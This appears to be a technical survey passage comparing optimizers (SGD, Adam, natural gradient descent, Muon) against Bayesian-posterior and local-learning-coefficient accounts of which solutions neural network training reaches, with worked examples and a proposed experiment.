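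For example, the steepness varies along the valley when K = ½S(y)x² with S(y) = 100 − 90y, for y between 0 and 1. With η = 0.05 the sharpness limit is 40, so only the part with y above 2/3 is stable. A run that enters at y = 0.6, where the sharpness is 46, multiplies x by −1.3 at each step. As x grows, the slope in the y direction, −45x², moves the run towards larger y until it passes 2/3 and the bouncing fades. The run stays in the same valley but settles in a different part of it. About 54% of the posterior probability in this valley lies at y below 2/3, and this share is the same at every temperature because λ is 1/2 along the whole floor.

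The central flow is a smooth equation for the path of such a run with the bouncing averaged out:

dw/dt = −η · [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

Here ∇L and ∇S are the slopes of the loss and the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. Cohen and colleagues calculate σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η, so they have no free parameter to fit. In a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900. After that, the central flow stayed close to the real run's weights, while gradient flow kept moving further away. The derivation is informal and covers only training without random batches, but the predictions were accurate for many kinds of network.

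So in realistic networks, gradient descent leaves the path that the loss alone would determine, and the step size determines where it leaves. This counts against the claim that the loss alone decides which parameters training finds. It is weaker evidence on free-energy ordering, because sharpness and λ measure different things and neither paper estimates λ. Most runs also move to a flatter part of the landscape near where they already were, as in the second valley, whereas in the first example a run has to leave one minimum for another. Cohen and colleagues mention "catapults", which are closer to the first example because a network that starts out too sharp for its step size jumps to a flatter region.

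Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, it usually drops at the end of training, as the network becomes confident in its predictions. *Flatland* (2026) notes that nobody can yet predict whether training at a given step size will reach the edge of stability, or how early. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from flat ones, so two runs that end at different sharpness may still have learned the same rule.

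### Step size and batch size as a temperature

Most training uses random batches, and the resulting noise also drives runs away from steep minima. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, propose that a single number controls the strength of this effect:

g ≈ ηn/b

Here n is the number of training examples and b is the batch size. Momentum multiplies g by 1/(1 − μ), so μ = 0.9 makes g ten times larger. If the gradient noise were uniform, g would be proportional to the temperature of SGD's tempered posterior.

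Smith and Le define this temperature for the loss summed over the training set. For the average loss, n cancels, and the effective number of examples N is proportional to b/η. On this account, adding training data without changing the step size or batch size does not concentrate an SGD run the way it concentrates a posterior.

Smith and Le tested the idea on a network with 800 hidden units and 1,000 images of digits. With η = 1, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. These results support g as the quantity that matters for accuracy. But they did not compare how often SGD reaches particular solutions with the probability of those solutions under a posterior. They calculated the Bayesian evidence only for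 logistic regression, which has no competing minima.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, an online tutorial with simulations, compares the two distributions for two models with two parameters each. The first model estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from 200 points. With batches of 10, theory gives the right temperature at a step size of η = 0.1, and the cloud of SGD positions at that step size matched the exact posterior. The cloud was too wide when the step size was four times larger and too narrow when it was four times smaller.

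The second model is a mixture of two bell curves with an unknown share a and an unknown position b, and its good settings lie near a cross, where a or b is zero. The theory predicts a round or oval cloud centred on the best fit, at a = 0.49 and b = 0.14, but the SGD run was centred at a = 0.31 and b = 0.20. The tutorial also reports that the predicted variances were ten times too large, but its formula leaves out the step size of 0.1. Including it gives variances of about 0.0004 and 0.0052, close to the measured 0.0005 and 0.0045. The theory fails mostly because of the oval approximation. The exact posterior's average, at a = 0.34 and b = 0.24, was much nearer to SGD's than the best fit was, although the two distributions still had different shapes.

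Even in an ordinary bowl, a single temperature describes SGD only if the curvature is the same in every direction. Near a minimum, SGD's noise and the pull back towards the bottom are often both proportional to the curvature. These effects cancel, so the weights spread out equally in every direction. That spread causes a hundred times more excess loss in a direction with a hundred times the curvature, whereas in a posterior every quadratic direction adds the same excess loss. Temperature measured by excess loss would therefore be about a hundred times higher at minimum A than at minimum B, for the same optimizer with the same small step size.

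Step size and batch size are also not interchangeable when it comes to stability. Suppose the curvature across the walls of A averages h over all examples, and varies between batches with variance s²/b. The typical squared distance from the floor shrinks only if (1 − ηh)² + η²s²/b is below 1, which means

η < 2h / (h² + s²/b)

When h = s = 100, a run with η = 0.005 and a batch size of 1 can stay in A, because η is below the limit of 0.01. A run with η = 0.05 and a batch size of 10 has the same η/b, and so the same temperature by Smith and Le's formula, but it cannot stay in A because the limit for that batch size is 0.018. Smith and Le found the same kind of limit in practice. Peak accuracy began to fall once η exceeded about 3, which they attributed to the size of the steps.

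*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) presents a model in which SGD with a large step size learns a weak feature that many examples share, while SGD with a small step size leaves that feature close to its starting value. This is another effect of large steps, and it does not involve choosing between minima. Each update moves the weights along a new irrelevant direction but also along the same shared feature, so the changes to that feature add up. The result assumes that the network's errors on examples with a strong feature do not shrink to zero.

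Some evidence also suggests that noise changes little. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise reached the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. If that holds generally, noise may matter mainly when a network sees the same examples many times.

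### Valleys where SGD stops moving

Flat valleys cause a different problem, because SGD's noise can vanish in them. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a set of experiments on losses with one or two parameters, shows how. The model predicts f(w) · z for an input z, where f is a polynomial in the parameters, and the labels are pure noise, so the best settings have f = 0. The gradient on one example with label e is

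∇f(w) · (f(w) · z² − e · z)

On the floor of a valley f is zero, but the label noise e still moves the parameters wherever ∇f is not zero. For f = ab, ∇f points sideways off each axis everywhere except at the centre, so SGD keeps leaving the floor and zigzags towards the centre. For f = a²b², ∇f is zero everywhere on both axes, so every batch gives a gradient of exactly zero there and the run stops.

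In the experiments, SGD runs on a valley with one steep direction moved along the floor towards the most degenerate point, as a posterior does when data accumulate, but they slowed as they approached and did not reach it. On a valley that was flatter than quadratic in every direction, the runs came near the floor and then stayed at a constant distance from the most degenerate point, although no barrier blocked them. The posterior concentrated at that point as the sample size grew, while the SGD runs remained spread out along the valley.

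A run with noise of equal strength in all directions would not get stuck. By Larsson's heuristic calculation, such noise produces the same inward drift of 1/x on the loss a⁴b⁴ as on a²b², and the run reaches the centre. The two kinds of noise therefore take runs to different end points on the same loss. Raising the temperature does not make them agree, because the stuck runs are spread widely along the valley, as at a high temperature, but stay close to its floor, as at a low one.

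The experiments ran for a limited number of steps. With more steps, a run slightly off the valley floor could in theory drift to the centre.

The same work tested one-dimensional losses with two separate minima. When one minimum was quadratic and the other was flatter, SGD runs escaped from the quadratic one at a steady rate until almost all were in the flatter one, where the posterior also concentrates. When both were flatter than quadratic, no run crossed from the less flat minimum to the flatter one, with or without momentum. More runs ended in the flatter minimum, but only because its basin was wider and more of them had started there.

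Escape from the bowl depended strongly on its sharpness and on the step size, and only weakly on the batch size. Moving the two minima apart raised the barrier between them, but it also sharpened the bowl and made escape easier. If temperature alone caused the escapes, step size and batch size should matter about equally, and a higher barrier should slow escape. The pattern looks more like the stability rule, with noise starting the escape.

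Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which learn the target's main directions one after another. Without label noise, SGD's noise along a direction peaks while the network is learning it and then falls to zero, so the run ends exactly where gradient flow does. With label noise, the final distribution along each direction is approximately that of a tempered posterior. In both cases SGD learns the directions in the same order as gradient flow, only more slowly. They cite a result by Wang and Jacot that is harder to reconcile with sampling from a posterior. In deep linear networks, SGD's noise can make the network lose a direction it has learned but cannot make it regain one, whereas Langevin noise can do both, as posterior sampling requires.

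### A posterior corrected for accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to keep the posterior by building SGD's difficulties into its temperature. Late in training, weights drift away from their starting point more slowly than a random walk would. A random walk's distance grows like the square root of time, but in their networks the distance grows like t^(1/d) with d above 2. Diffusion through porous material behaves in this way, so they treat the low-loss regions as pores. λ measures how much room the pores have, and a second number, the spectral dimension d_s, measures how quickly SGD spreads into that room. A relation from the physics of porous materials gives d = 2λ/d_s. Over a length scale ξ, the run then diffuses at a rate

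D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

and its local steady state is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ is the strength of the downhill pull. D/γ therefore acts as the temperature. For ξ above 1, D falls as λ rises, which is the case Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe. For ξ below 1 it rises with λ, so the direction of the correction depends on which ξ one picks.

The derivation needs small steps, large batches, a λ that is constant within each region, and a steady state. The conference abstract qualifies the steady state with "if it exists", since SGD's noise can also keep weights circulating without ever settling. The weakest part is the argument for replacing uneven noise with a single number. The paper shows that the difference between the actual noise and even noise becomes arbitrarily small as the step size shrinks or the batch grows. But all the noise shrinks in that limit, and it can stay just as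 uneven relative to its own size.

They tested the drift in image classifiers and small language models, and the power law explained at least 98% of the variation. This supports slow diffusion but not a role for λ. The fitted slope is d_s/2λ, and they calculate d_s from that slope and λ, so any other value of λ would fit equally well. For the two ResNet image classifiers the slope was 0.004, so the distance grows by only about 3% over 2,000 steps.

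The direct comparison with a posterior used a much smaller problem, in which a network with two hidden layers of 64 units separates two interlocking crescents of points. The researchers used SGD to train 500 copies from different starting weights on 512 points, for 200 passes through the data with batches of 128, and discarded the copies that did not converge. They then sampled an approximate posterior with Langevin dynamics, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how many SGD solutions and posterior samples fell in each cluster. One cluster held a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior samples. After the correction for accessibility, the two distributions were almost the same, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

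Two choices make this agreement less impressive. Hennick and De Baerdemacker started the sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. A sampler that starts there may not show how much probability a posterior gives to distant clusters, and it will miss any region that SGD never reached. They also chose ξ = 0.5 because it gave the best match, and with only a few clusters to match, adjusting ξ could produce much of the agreement. When ξ is below 1, as it is here, D rises with λ, contrary to their description. A stronger test would set ξ on one problem and use that value to predict the clusters on another, with a sampler that starts from the prior.

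### Looking for a reversal in a trained network

To show a reversal in a realistic network, researchers would need the training loss, λ and some estimate of the constant terms for two solutions. They would also need evidence that changing the step size moves runs from the solution with lower free energy to the other. None of the experiments above has all of this. The edge-of-stability work measures sharpness precisely in realistic networks but doesn't measure λ, while λ is known only for the toy landscapes, which have one or two parameters.

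Step-size sweeps show that flatness alone can be a misleading guide to accuracy. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) trained digit classifiers with batches of 128 and used a measure of sharpness that does not depend on the parameters' units. Raising the step size η from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered this sharpness from about 73,000 to 168 and raised test accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, sharpness kept falling as η rose to 0.1, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.9% because training did not converge at the largest step sizes. The sweep used a single seed.

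Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated λ while varying the step size, on handwritten digits. The step size correlated clearly with d_s but little with λ. If this holds in larger networks, the step size may affect how freely a run moves more than which λ it reaches. In the same experiments, networks trained with Adam had a lower average λ than those trained with SGD (3.1 against 12.5), but also lower test accuracy (90.4% against 94.1%). The estimates varied so much between runs that the difference in λ may not be reliable.

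A practical experiment could reuse the step-size cut of Cohen and colleagues. One would train copies of a network from the same starting weights, some with large steps and some with small, then switch them all to the same small step size for a long final phase and estimate the loss and the LLC at the end. If the copies trained with large steps settled at both a higher loss and a higher LLC, no temperature could explain the difference. If they moved to the solutions the other copies had found, the step size would have mattered only while it was large.

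## Natural gradient descent and SGD compared by learning coefficient

Few of the step-size experiments measured λ. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) trained the same networks on the same images with SGD and with natural gradient descent (NGD). They found that NGD ended at solutions with higher LLCs.

### How natural gradient descent works

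To measure distance by changes in the network's outputs, NGD uses the Fisher information matrix F, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the weights. The update multiplies the slope by the inverse of this matrix:

w ← w − η · F⁻¹ · g(w)

Near a good minimum, F is close to the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. With η = 0.01, an SGD step covers the whole distance to the bottom in the steep direction and 0.01% of it in the gentle one. An NGD step covers 1% of the distance in both directions.

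With very small steps, NGD follows the same path whatever coordinates are used for the weights. The path of ordinary gradient descent changes with the coordinates, so which method is faster can depend on them too. *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence* (2025) proves that NGD with very small steps is faster than ordinary gradient descent in one standard set of coordinates and slower in another.

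Many directions in a neural network barely affect the outputs, so F⁻¹ is enormous there and the steps would be far too long. Saghir and colleagues therefore add the same small number, κ, to F in every direction:

F_s = F + κI, with κ = (α/d) · max(trace F, ε)

Here I is the identity matrix, d is the number of weights, and the trace of F is its sum over all directions. So κ is a fraction α of the average sensitivity, and ε matters only if the trace falls below it. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of α, which must be a misprint, since it would reduce F instead of smoothing it.)

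In a direction where F has the value f, the smoothed update multiplies the slope by 1/(f + κ). Without smoothing, the multiplier for the gentle direction in the example is 10,000 times the multiplier for the steep one. With κ = 1 the ratio is about 100, and with κ = 10,000 the multipliers are within 1% of each other, so NGD is nearly the same as SGD with a step size of η/κ.

Smoothing also changes how the weights spread around a minimum. If the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, the variance in a direction with curvature f settles at about

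η / (2B(f + κ))

where B is the batch size. Without smoothing, this is the variance of a tempered posterior with N = 2B/η. For the main settings of Saghir and colleagues, a batch size of 128 and η = 0.01, N would be 25,600. With heavy smoothing, the spread is the same in every direction, as it is for SGD. So inside an ordinary bowl, NGD behaves more like a Bayesian posterior than SGD does. It does not follow that it chooses between distant valleys as a posterior would.

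Saghir and colleagues expected natural gradient descent (NGD) to avoid degenerate solutions. Many eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix F are tiny at such solutions, so multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ produces large updates that could move the parameters away from them.

### What the experiments found

They trained fully connected networks of several sizes and convolutional networks modelled on LeNet-5. The training data were small greyscale images, of handwritten digits in MNIST and of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. After each pass through the data they estimated the LLC and the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter.

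The local learning coefficient (LLC) was higher under natural gradient descent (NGD) than under SGD for every network size plotted, with either one or two hidden layers. The least significant difference had a p-value below 10⁻⁸ on any reading of the printed figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The Hessian trace was also higher under NGD. Late in training, the LLC levelled off for both optimizers while the trace kept falling, so the two quantities do not measure the same thing.

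Reducing either α or ε raised the LLC of the NGD solutions. Reducing them is a useful check because it moves the optimizer gradually towards SGD while the rest of the training setup stays the same.

In another experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units using SGD until its LLC stabilised. They then continued training one copy with SGD and another with NGD. The LLC often rose after the switch to NGD, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. In one Fashion-MNIST run, the LLC rose steadily after the switch although the length of the updates barely changed. On MNIST, a larger NGD step size made the LLC rise faster and level off higher.

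To test whether longer steps alone could explain the rise, they raised the SGD step size a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, when the copies split. The LLC did not increase. They conclude that the direction of NGD's steps, rather than their length, leads it away from degenerate solutions.

The same control weakens part of their explanation. When SGD's step size increased, the training and validation loss fell sharply, so the checkpoint was still some way from a minimum. This makes it doubtful that SGD had settled near a highly degenerate minimum from which NGD then escaped.

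### Why higher LLCs do not settle the question

The experiments show that the optimizer changes the degeneracy of the solution that training reaches, at least within a normal training budget. The optimizers therefore cannot all be sampling from the same posterior at the same temperature, but they could be sampling from it at different temperatures. If the NGD networks also had lower training loss, a lower temperature for NGD could explain the results.

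Saghir and colleagues did not compare NGD and SGD at the same loss. NGD may have been further along in training, since the LLC usually rises as the loss falls. In their own overfitting experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the LLC and the Hessian trace rose steadily under both optimizers. Plotting each run's LLC against its training loss, instead of the number of passes through the data, would be an easy way to check. If NGD and SGD followed the same curve, the optimizer might affect only the speed of training.

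They also estimated nL + λ log n, the leading terms of the free energy, during training. Comparing this quantity between optimizers would have tested the free-energy ordering more directly, but they show the estimates only for an overfitting NGD run.

A higher LLC also does not mean that NGD learned a different rule. Saghir and colleagues did not compare the predictions of the two sets of networks or test them on off-distribution inputs. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, networks of every width learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), although the LLC grew in proportion to the width. The Hessian trace is no better as a sign of different behaviour, since *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly.

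### Other comparisons between optimizers

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 11-million-parameter image classifier, on CIFAR-10 while varying one SGD setting at a time. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) and higher test accuracy, in most cases with training loss close to zero. All three changes raise the temperature in Smith and Le's formula, so a tempered posterior would also shift toward lower LLC. This is some of the better evidence for the landscape view with one adjustable temperature, although the experiment tests only the direction of the effect.

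They also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, a variant designed to minimise the local free energy. They trained a network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST 80 times with each optimizer. As they had expected, entropy-SGD reached lower LLCs. All the estimates were around 1,000 and varied little between runs of the same optimizer. But entropy-SGD minimises a different objective from SGD, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

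*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering seven optimizers on modular addition. It reports that the LLC of one block of the network differed about thirtyfold between SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. The amount of weight decay also differed between the two, and weight decay acts like a prior that favours small weights, so the optimizer may not be the cause of the difference in LLC.

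Shirodkar also measures individual flat directions without sampling. If the directions are independent, one along which the loss grows like the distance to the power 2k contributes 1/(2k) to λ. Some standard optimizers left the flat directions too diffuse to measure, but an optimizer that makes its updates orthogonal produced clean ones. An LLC difference between optimizers may therefore partly reflect how easy their solutions are to measure.

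Training schedules can reverse a ranking of optimizers, at least for sharpness. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares SGD, Adam and Muon, which reshapes each layer's update so that no direction dominates. It uses a measure of sharpness that adjusts for the size of the weights:

| Optimizer | Fixed step size | Scheduled step size |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
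| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Muon reached the flattest solutions of the three optimizers with a fixed step size and the sharpest with a step-size schedule. In the same experiments, sharpness predicted the gap between training and test accuracy within each optimizer but not between optimizers. Nobody has shown whether the LLC ranking of SGD and NGD would stay the same under a similar change in step size.

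Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat regions, so it would be a natural case to test. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of LLCs for SAM and SGD.

### Can two LLCs be matched?

The theoretical LLC is a property of the solution, but an estimate of it also depends on the sampler. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, changing the sampler's step size and γ, the strength of the pull back to the starting point, can change the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude. Lau and colleagues find that steps that are too small give low estimates because the sampler does not reach equilibrium, while overly large steps give high estimates or make the calculation fail. A very strong pull hides the shape of the loss, and a weak one lets the sampler reach neighbouring solutions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker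 note that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the theoretical LLC, because the most degenerate point inside it determines the value.

Researchers choose the estimator's settings in two ways. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) picks a value of γ at which small adjustments do not change the estimate. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) sweeps over step sizes and temperatures on a few checkpoints, marks the chains that diverge, and then applies one setting to all the networks. The final estimates use eight chains of 4,000 steps and discard the first 2,500 steps of each.

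Using the same sampler settings for every network is fair only if the optimizers leave the weights on similar scales. In a ReLU network, one can multiply one layer by 1,000 and divide the next by 1,000 without changing any output. Lau and colleagues found that their estimate stayed the same under such rescaling across eight orders of magnitude, but only after they adjusted the sampler's step for each layer by hand. Equally degenerate solutions could therefore get different estimates if their optimizers scale the layers differently. The LLC estimates must also use one fixed loss function for every model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* recommends this even if the models trained with different settings.

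Estimates can also be negative, and not only at the saddles of deep linear networks. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative estimate as a sign that training stopped short of a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the size of the error when the loss is a plain slope with no curvature. The usual estimate is then

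−(nβ)² · |g|² / γ

where |g| is the steepness of the slope. With 60,000 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450. A slope of only 0.001 gives an estimate of about −30 at γ = 1 and −0.3 at γ = 100. Real networks have curvature that limits this effect, but a run that has not quite converged can still have an LLC estimate that is much too low.

Cai's alternative estimates λ from the variance of the loss during sampling, so it does not need the loss at the starting point. On the same slope, it gives the same number with a positive sign. Disagreement between the two estimates is therefore a warning that training has not reached a minimum. The variance method needs a correction for batch noise. At one stage of Cai's MNIST experiments, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

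Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on deep linear networks, whose LLCs are known exactly. They ran 100 problems in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. At some step sizes, plain Langevin sampling was accurate on average even though a significant share of its chains failed. RMSProp-SGLD, a version that adapts the step for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly by LLC. When its steps were too large, its estimates were absurdly high, so the error was easy to spot.

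This is encouraging for rough comparisons like the one between NGD and SGD. But the samplers started from exact solutions of linear networks, and ordinary networks have no comparable known answers to check the estimates against.

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate has some error because the training set is random. Hitchcock and Hoogland quote a theorem of Watanabe's that the variance of the estimate is at most about λ/(2 log n) when the network can represent the truth exactly. For λ = 1,000 and 60,000 examples, the standard deviation can be as large as 6.7, or 0.7% of λ. The free energy multiplies λ by log n, which is about 11 here, so a difference of 6.7 changes the posterior odds by a factor of around 10³². Two large networks can therefore have LLCs that match within measurement error while one has almost all the posterior probability. For λ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the standard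 deviation is at most about 0.7, and averaging over many runs can make it small enough for the estimate to be useful.

One could instead match the local volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimate, since their method works away from minima and needs no pull back to the starting point. But the method underestimates volume, and the size of that error could differ between optimizers.

### The matched-pair experiment in full

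A difference between one matched pair of runs proves little, because two samples from the same posterior can also be different solutions by chance. The experiment should instead measure how often each optimizer reaches each of two solutions. The task should have two rules that both fit every training example but predict different labels for other inputs. For example, an object's shape and colour could both predict its label in the training data. The network should be small enough to have a local learning coefficient (LLC) of about 10.

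| Part of the experiment | Proposed choice |
|---|---|
| Optimizers | SGD and Adam, or SGD and NGD, with no weight decay |
| Runs | 200 seeds per optimizer, with a new training set of 10,000 examples per seed |
| Shared between optimizers | The training set and starting weights for each seed |
| Loss | Average training losses for the two rules within 0.00004 of each other |
| LLC | Average LLCs for the two rules within 0.3 of each other |
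| Temperature | Effective sample sizes within a factor of two, for example 10,000 and 5,000 |

The limits on loss and LLC differences apply both between rules and between optimizers for the same rule. At the limits in the table, the remaining differences between the rules could shift the log-odds between optimizers by about 0.4, half from the loss and half from the LLC. For comparison, a change from 50% to 70% of runs shifts the log-odds by 0.85. If 100 runs of one optimizer follow each rule, the standard error of the LLC difference is about 0.1 in the ideal case, so the limit of 0.3 is measurable. Using a new training set for each seed matters because runs on the same training set share part of the error, which averaging would not remove.

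Experimenters should train until the loss on the full training set stops falling and then estimate the LLC with both the usual method and Cai's. They should tune the sampler on networks from both optimizers, fix its settings before the main runs, and report how many runs they discard. Discarding more runs from one optimizer than from the other could create a difference in the proportions.

They should also choose the off-distribution probes before training. About 1,000 inputs on which the rules disagree, such as familiar shapes in the wrong colours, would be enough to classify each network. A second set with noise or rotation could reveal differences that neither rule predicts.

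Comparing hidden layers would test whether networks that follow the same rule implement it in the same way. Hidden units have no fixed order, so one would compare how similarly each network represents every pair of probe inputs. One could then train a simple classifier on the similarities from half of the seeds to predict which optimizer trained a network, and test it on the other half.

As in the test of different histories, the baseline for all of these comparisons is how much runs with different seeds differ, measured here between pairs of runs with the same optimizer.

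The landscape view predicts that both optimizers reach each rule about equally often. With 200 runs per optimizer, chance would usually keep the two proportions within ten percentage points of each other. A gap of 20 points or more would favour the trajectory view if it persists when the step size and batch size change. To check whether temperature is responsible, one would plot the log-odds of the two rules against the measured temperature for each optimizer. Temperature explains the gap if both sets of points fall on one curve, but not if they form two.

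The results of Saghir and colleagues suggest that NGD and SGD might never reach solutions with the same LLC. There would then be no matched pair to test, and only a reversed ordering could distinguish the two views.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this experiment, though it would need little compute. The 160 MNIST runs of Lau and colleagues, including the LLC estimates, took about 27 GPU hours. At that rate, 400 runs would take 67 GPU hours, and running all 400 at each of three step sizes would take 200.

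## SGD, Adam and Muon learning different rules from the same data

The matched-pair experiment needs a task with two rules that both fit the training data. Several recent papers use such tasks and find that the optimizer affects which rule a network learns. None of them estimates the learning coefficient, so a difference in loss, complexity or temperature could still explain each result.

### How Adam and Muon change the step

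Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its slope and one of its squared slope, and combines them:

step = −η · (average slope) / √(average squared slope)

If a weight's slope is steady, the ratio is about 1 in size. Adam then moves the weight by about η per step whether the slope is 1 or 0.001, while SGD would move it a thousand times as far in the first case as in the second. Without the averaging, Adam moves every weight by exactly η in its downhill direction, a rule called sign gradient descent.

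Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. Any update to a matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the nonzero strengths to about 1. If an update has strengths of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves the layer 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves it about equally far in both. Theorists often study a simpler version, spectral gradient descent, which makes the strengths exactly equal and has no momentum.

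### Adam and SGD on three clusters

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem with two inputs and three clusters of points. In one setting, the negative examples lie around (−0.375, 0) and the positive ones around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The best classifier has a bent boundary and labels points positive roughly where 2x₁ + |x₂| > 0. The straight boundary x₁ = 0 does almost as well.

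Gradient descent on the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network provably turns every hidden unit towards the x₁ axis. The network's prediction then depends only on the sign of x₁, so its boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0. Under sign gradient descent, the units that push the output towards the positive class settle at 45 degrees, half of them pointing along (1, 1) and half along (1, −1). The units that push it towards the negative class point along (−1, 0). Just to the left of the line x₁ = 0, with x₂ above zero, the active units add up to something proportional to 3x₁ + x₂, so this boundary bends in the same way as the best one.

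The 45-degree angle comes from the coordinate axes, because sign gradient descent moves both weights of a unit equally far at each step, however different their gradients are. Rotating the data would rotate gradient descent's solution, and also the posterior if the prior is the same in all directions. It generally would not rotate sign gradient descent's solution by the same angle, so that solution cannot match the posterior at every angle.

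These proofs use a linear loss that has no minimum, so the weights grow forever and λ is undefined. The more useful evidence comes from training on 5,000 points with the ordinary classification loss. At a comparable training loss, Adam again found a bent boundary and gradient descent a nearly straight one. Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher, and the gap ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 points in other versions of the problem. Both methods used all the data at every step, so there was no gradient noise to act as a temperature. But if the runs stopped before reaching a minimum, the difference might simply be because gradient descent was further from finishing.

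### Data with a shortcut

Vasudeva and colleagues also compare the two optimizers on data where an easy cue predicts the label during training but is unreliable in testing.

| Test | Easy cue | SGD | Adam | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped in testing | Patch colour | 66.6% | 86% | Both stopped at 0.005 |
| Strings of 50 bits | One bit that usually agrees with the label | 89.6% | 97.9% | Comparable |
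| Digit above a photograph, worst group | The digit | 0.8% | 14.2% | Not matched |
| Birds on land or water, worst group | The background | 72.0% | 73.4% | Not matched |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% | 69.6% | Not matched |

The worst group is the combination of label and cue on which the network does worst.

The coloured-patch test comes closest to a matched pair. Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a linear model on the task, and its predictions matched those of SGD's network on 95.5% of the test images, against 84% for Adam's. This is their only measure of complexity, and it describes the predictions, not the volume of good settings around the solution. If the solution that relies on the patch has the lower λ, the posterior would favour it at equal loss and every temperature, unless the constant terms outweighed the difference in λ. Adam's preference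 for the digits would then be hard to explain. If the digit solution has the lower λ, SGD departs from the posterior instead. However, the loss could still fall below the 0.005 at which the networks were compared, and Vasudeva and colleagues report one accuracy per optimizer, with no spread between seeds.

In the bit-string test, a complicated function of eight bits determines the label, and a ninth bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. A network that used only the ninth bit would score 90%, about what SGD scored. The gap between SGD and Adam depends heavily on the starting weights. With PyTorch's defaults, SGD reached 95.6% and Adam 97.3%, so the gap fell from 8.3 points to 1.7.

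Adam's network did better than SGD's on the images that pair a digit with a photograph, but it still misclassified 86% of the worst group. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on that group rose to 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD, so the hidden layers of both networks contained information about the photographs that their original last layers did not use.

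The tests on natural data are weaker evidence. On the bird images, the gap is smaller than the variation between Adam's runs, and Vasudeva and colleagues tried four settings for Adam but took SGD's settings from earlier work. On the toxic comments, SGD's average accuracy was also about 11 points lower, so SGD had probably learned the task less well overall.

### Muon and saddles

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that Muon's speed has a drawback. Gradient descent trains a two-layer linear network in steps, pausing near a saddle before learning each new direction. The slope towards the next direction is tiny there, but Muon scales it up to full size and so leaves the saddle at once.

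Under spectral gradient descent from very small weights, each layer's strength in a direction grows at a constant speed, so their product grows as

a(t) = min(t², s)

where s is the target's strength in that direction. All the directions grow together until the weakest is complete. A direction with strength 1 is complete at time 1 and one with strength 2 at time 1.41, so the weaker direction finishes first. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified attention layer, in which gradient descent learns one attention head at a time and spectral gradient descent learns them all at once.

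In a linear network, both methods end with the same function if the data determine the answer. The difference between them can matter when the data allow several solutions, because gradient descent spends some time at a simple partial solution and then builds on it.

### A digit and a pixel

To test this outside linear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position indicated the digit, so either cue was enough to label every training image. They then tested a small convolutional network on images where the two cues disagreed. When trained with SGD, the network labeled these images by the digit's shape more often than by the pixel, and it still did so after 100 passes through the data. Training with Muon made it use the pixel more often than the shape.

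Both networks had learned both cues, since a simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer could identify either one perfectly. The optimizers therefore differed in how much each cue influenced the final answer.

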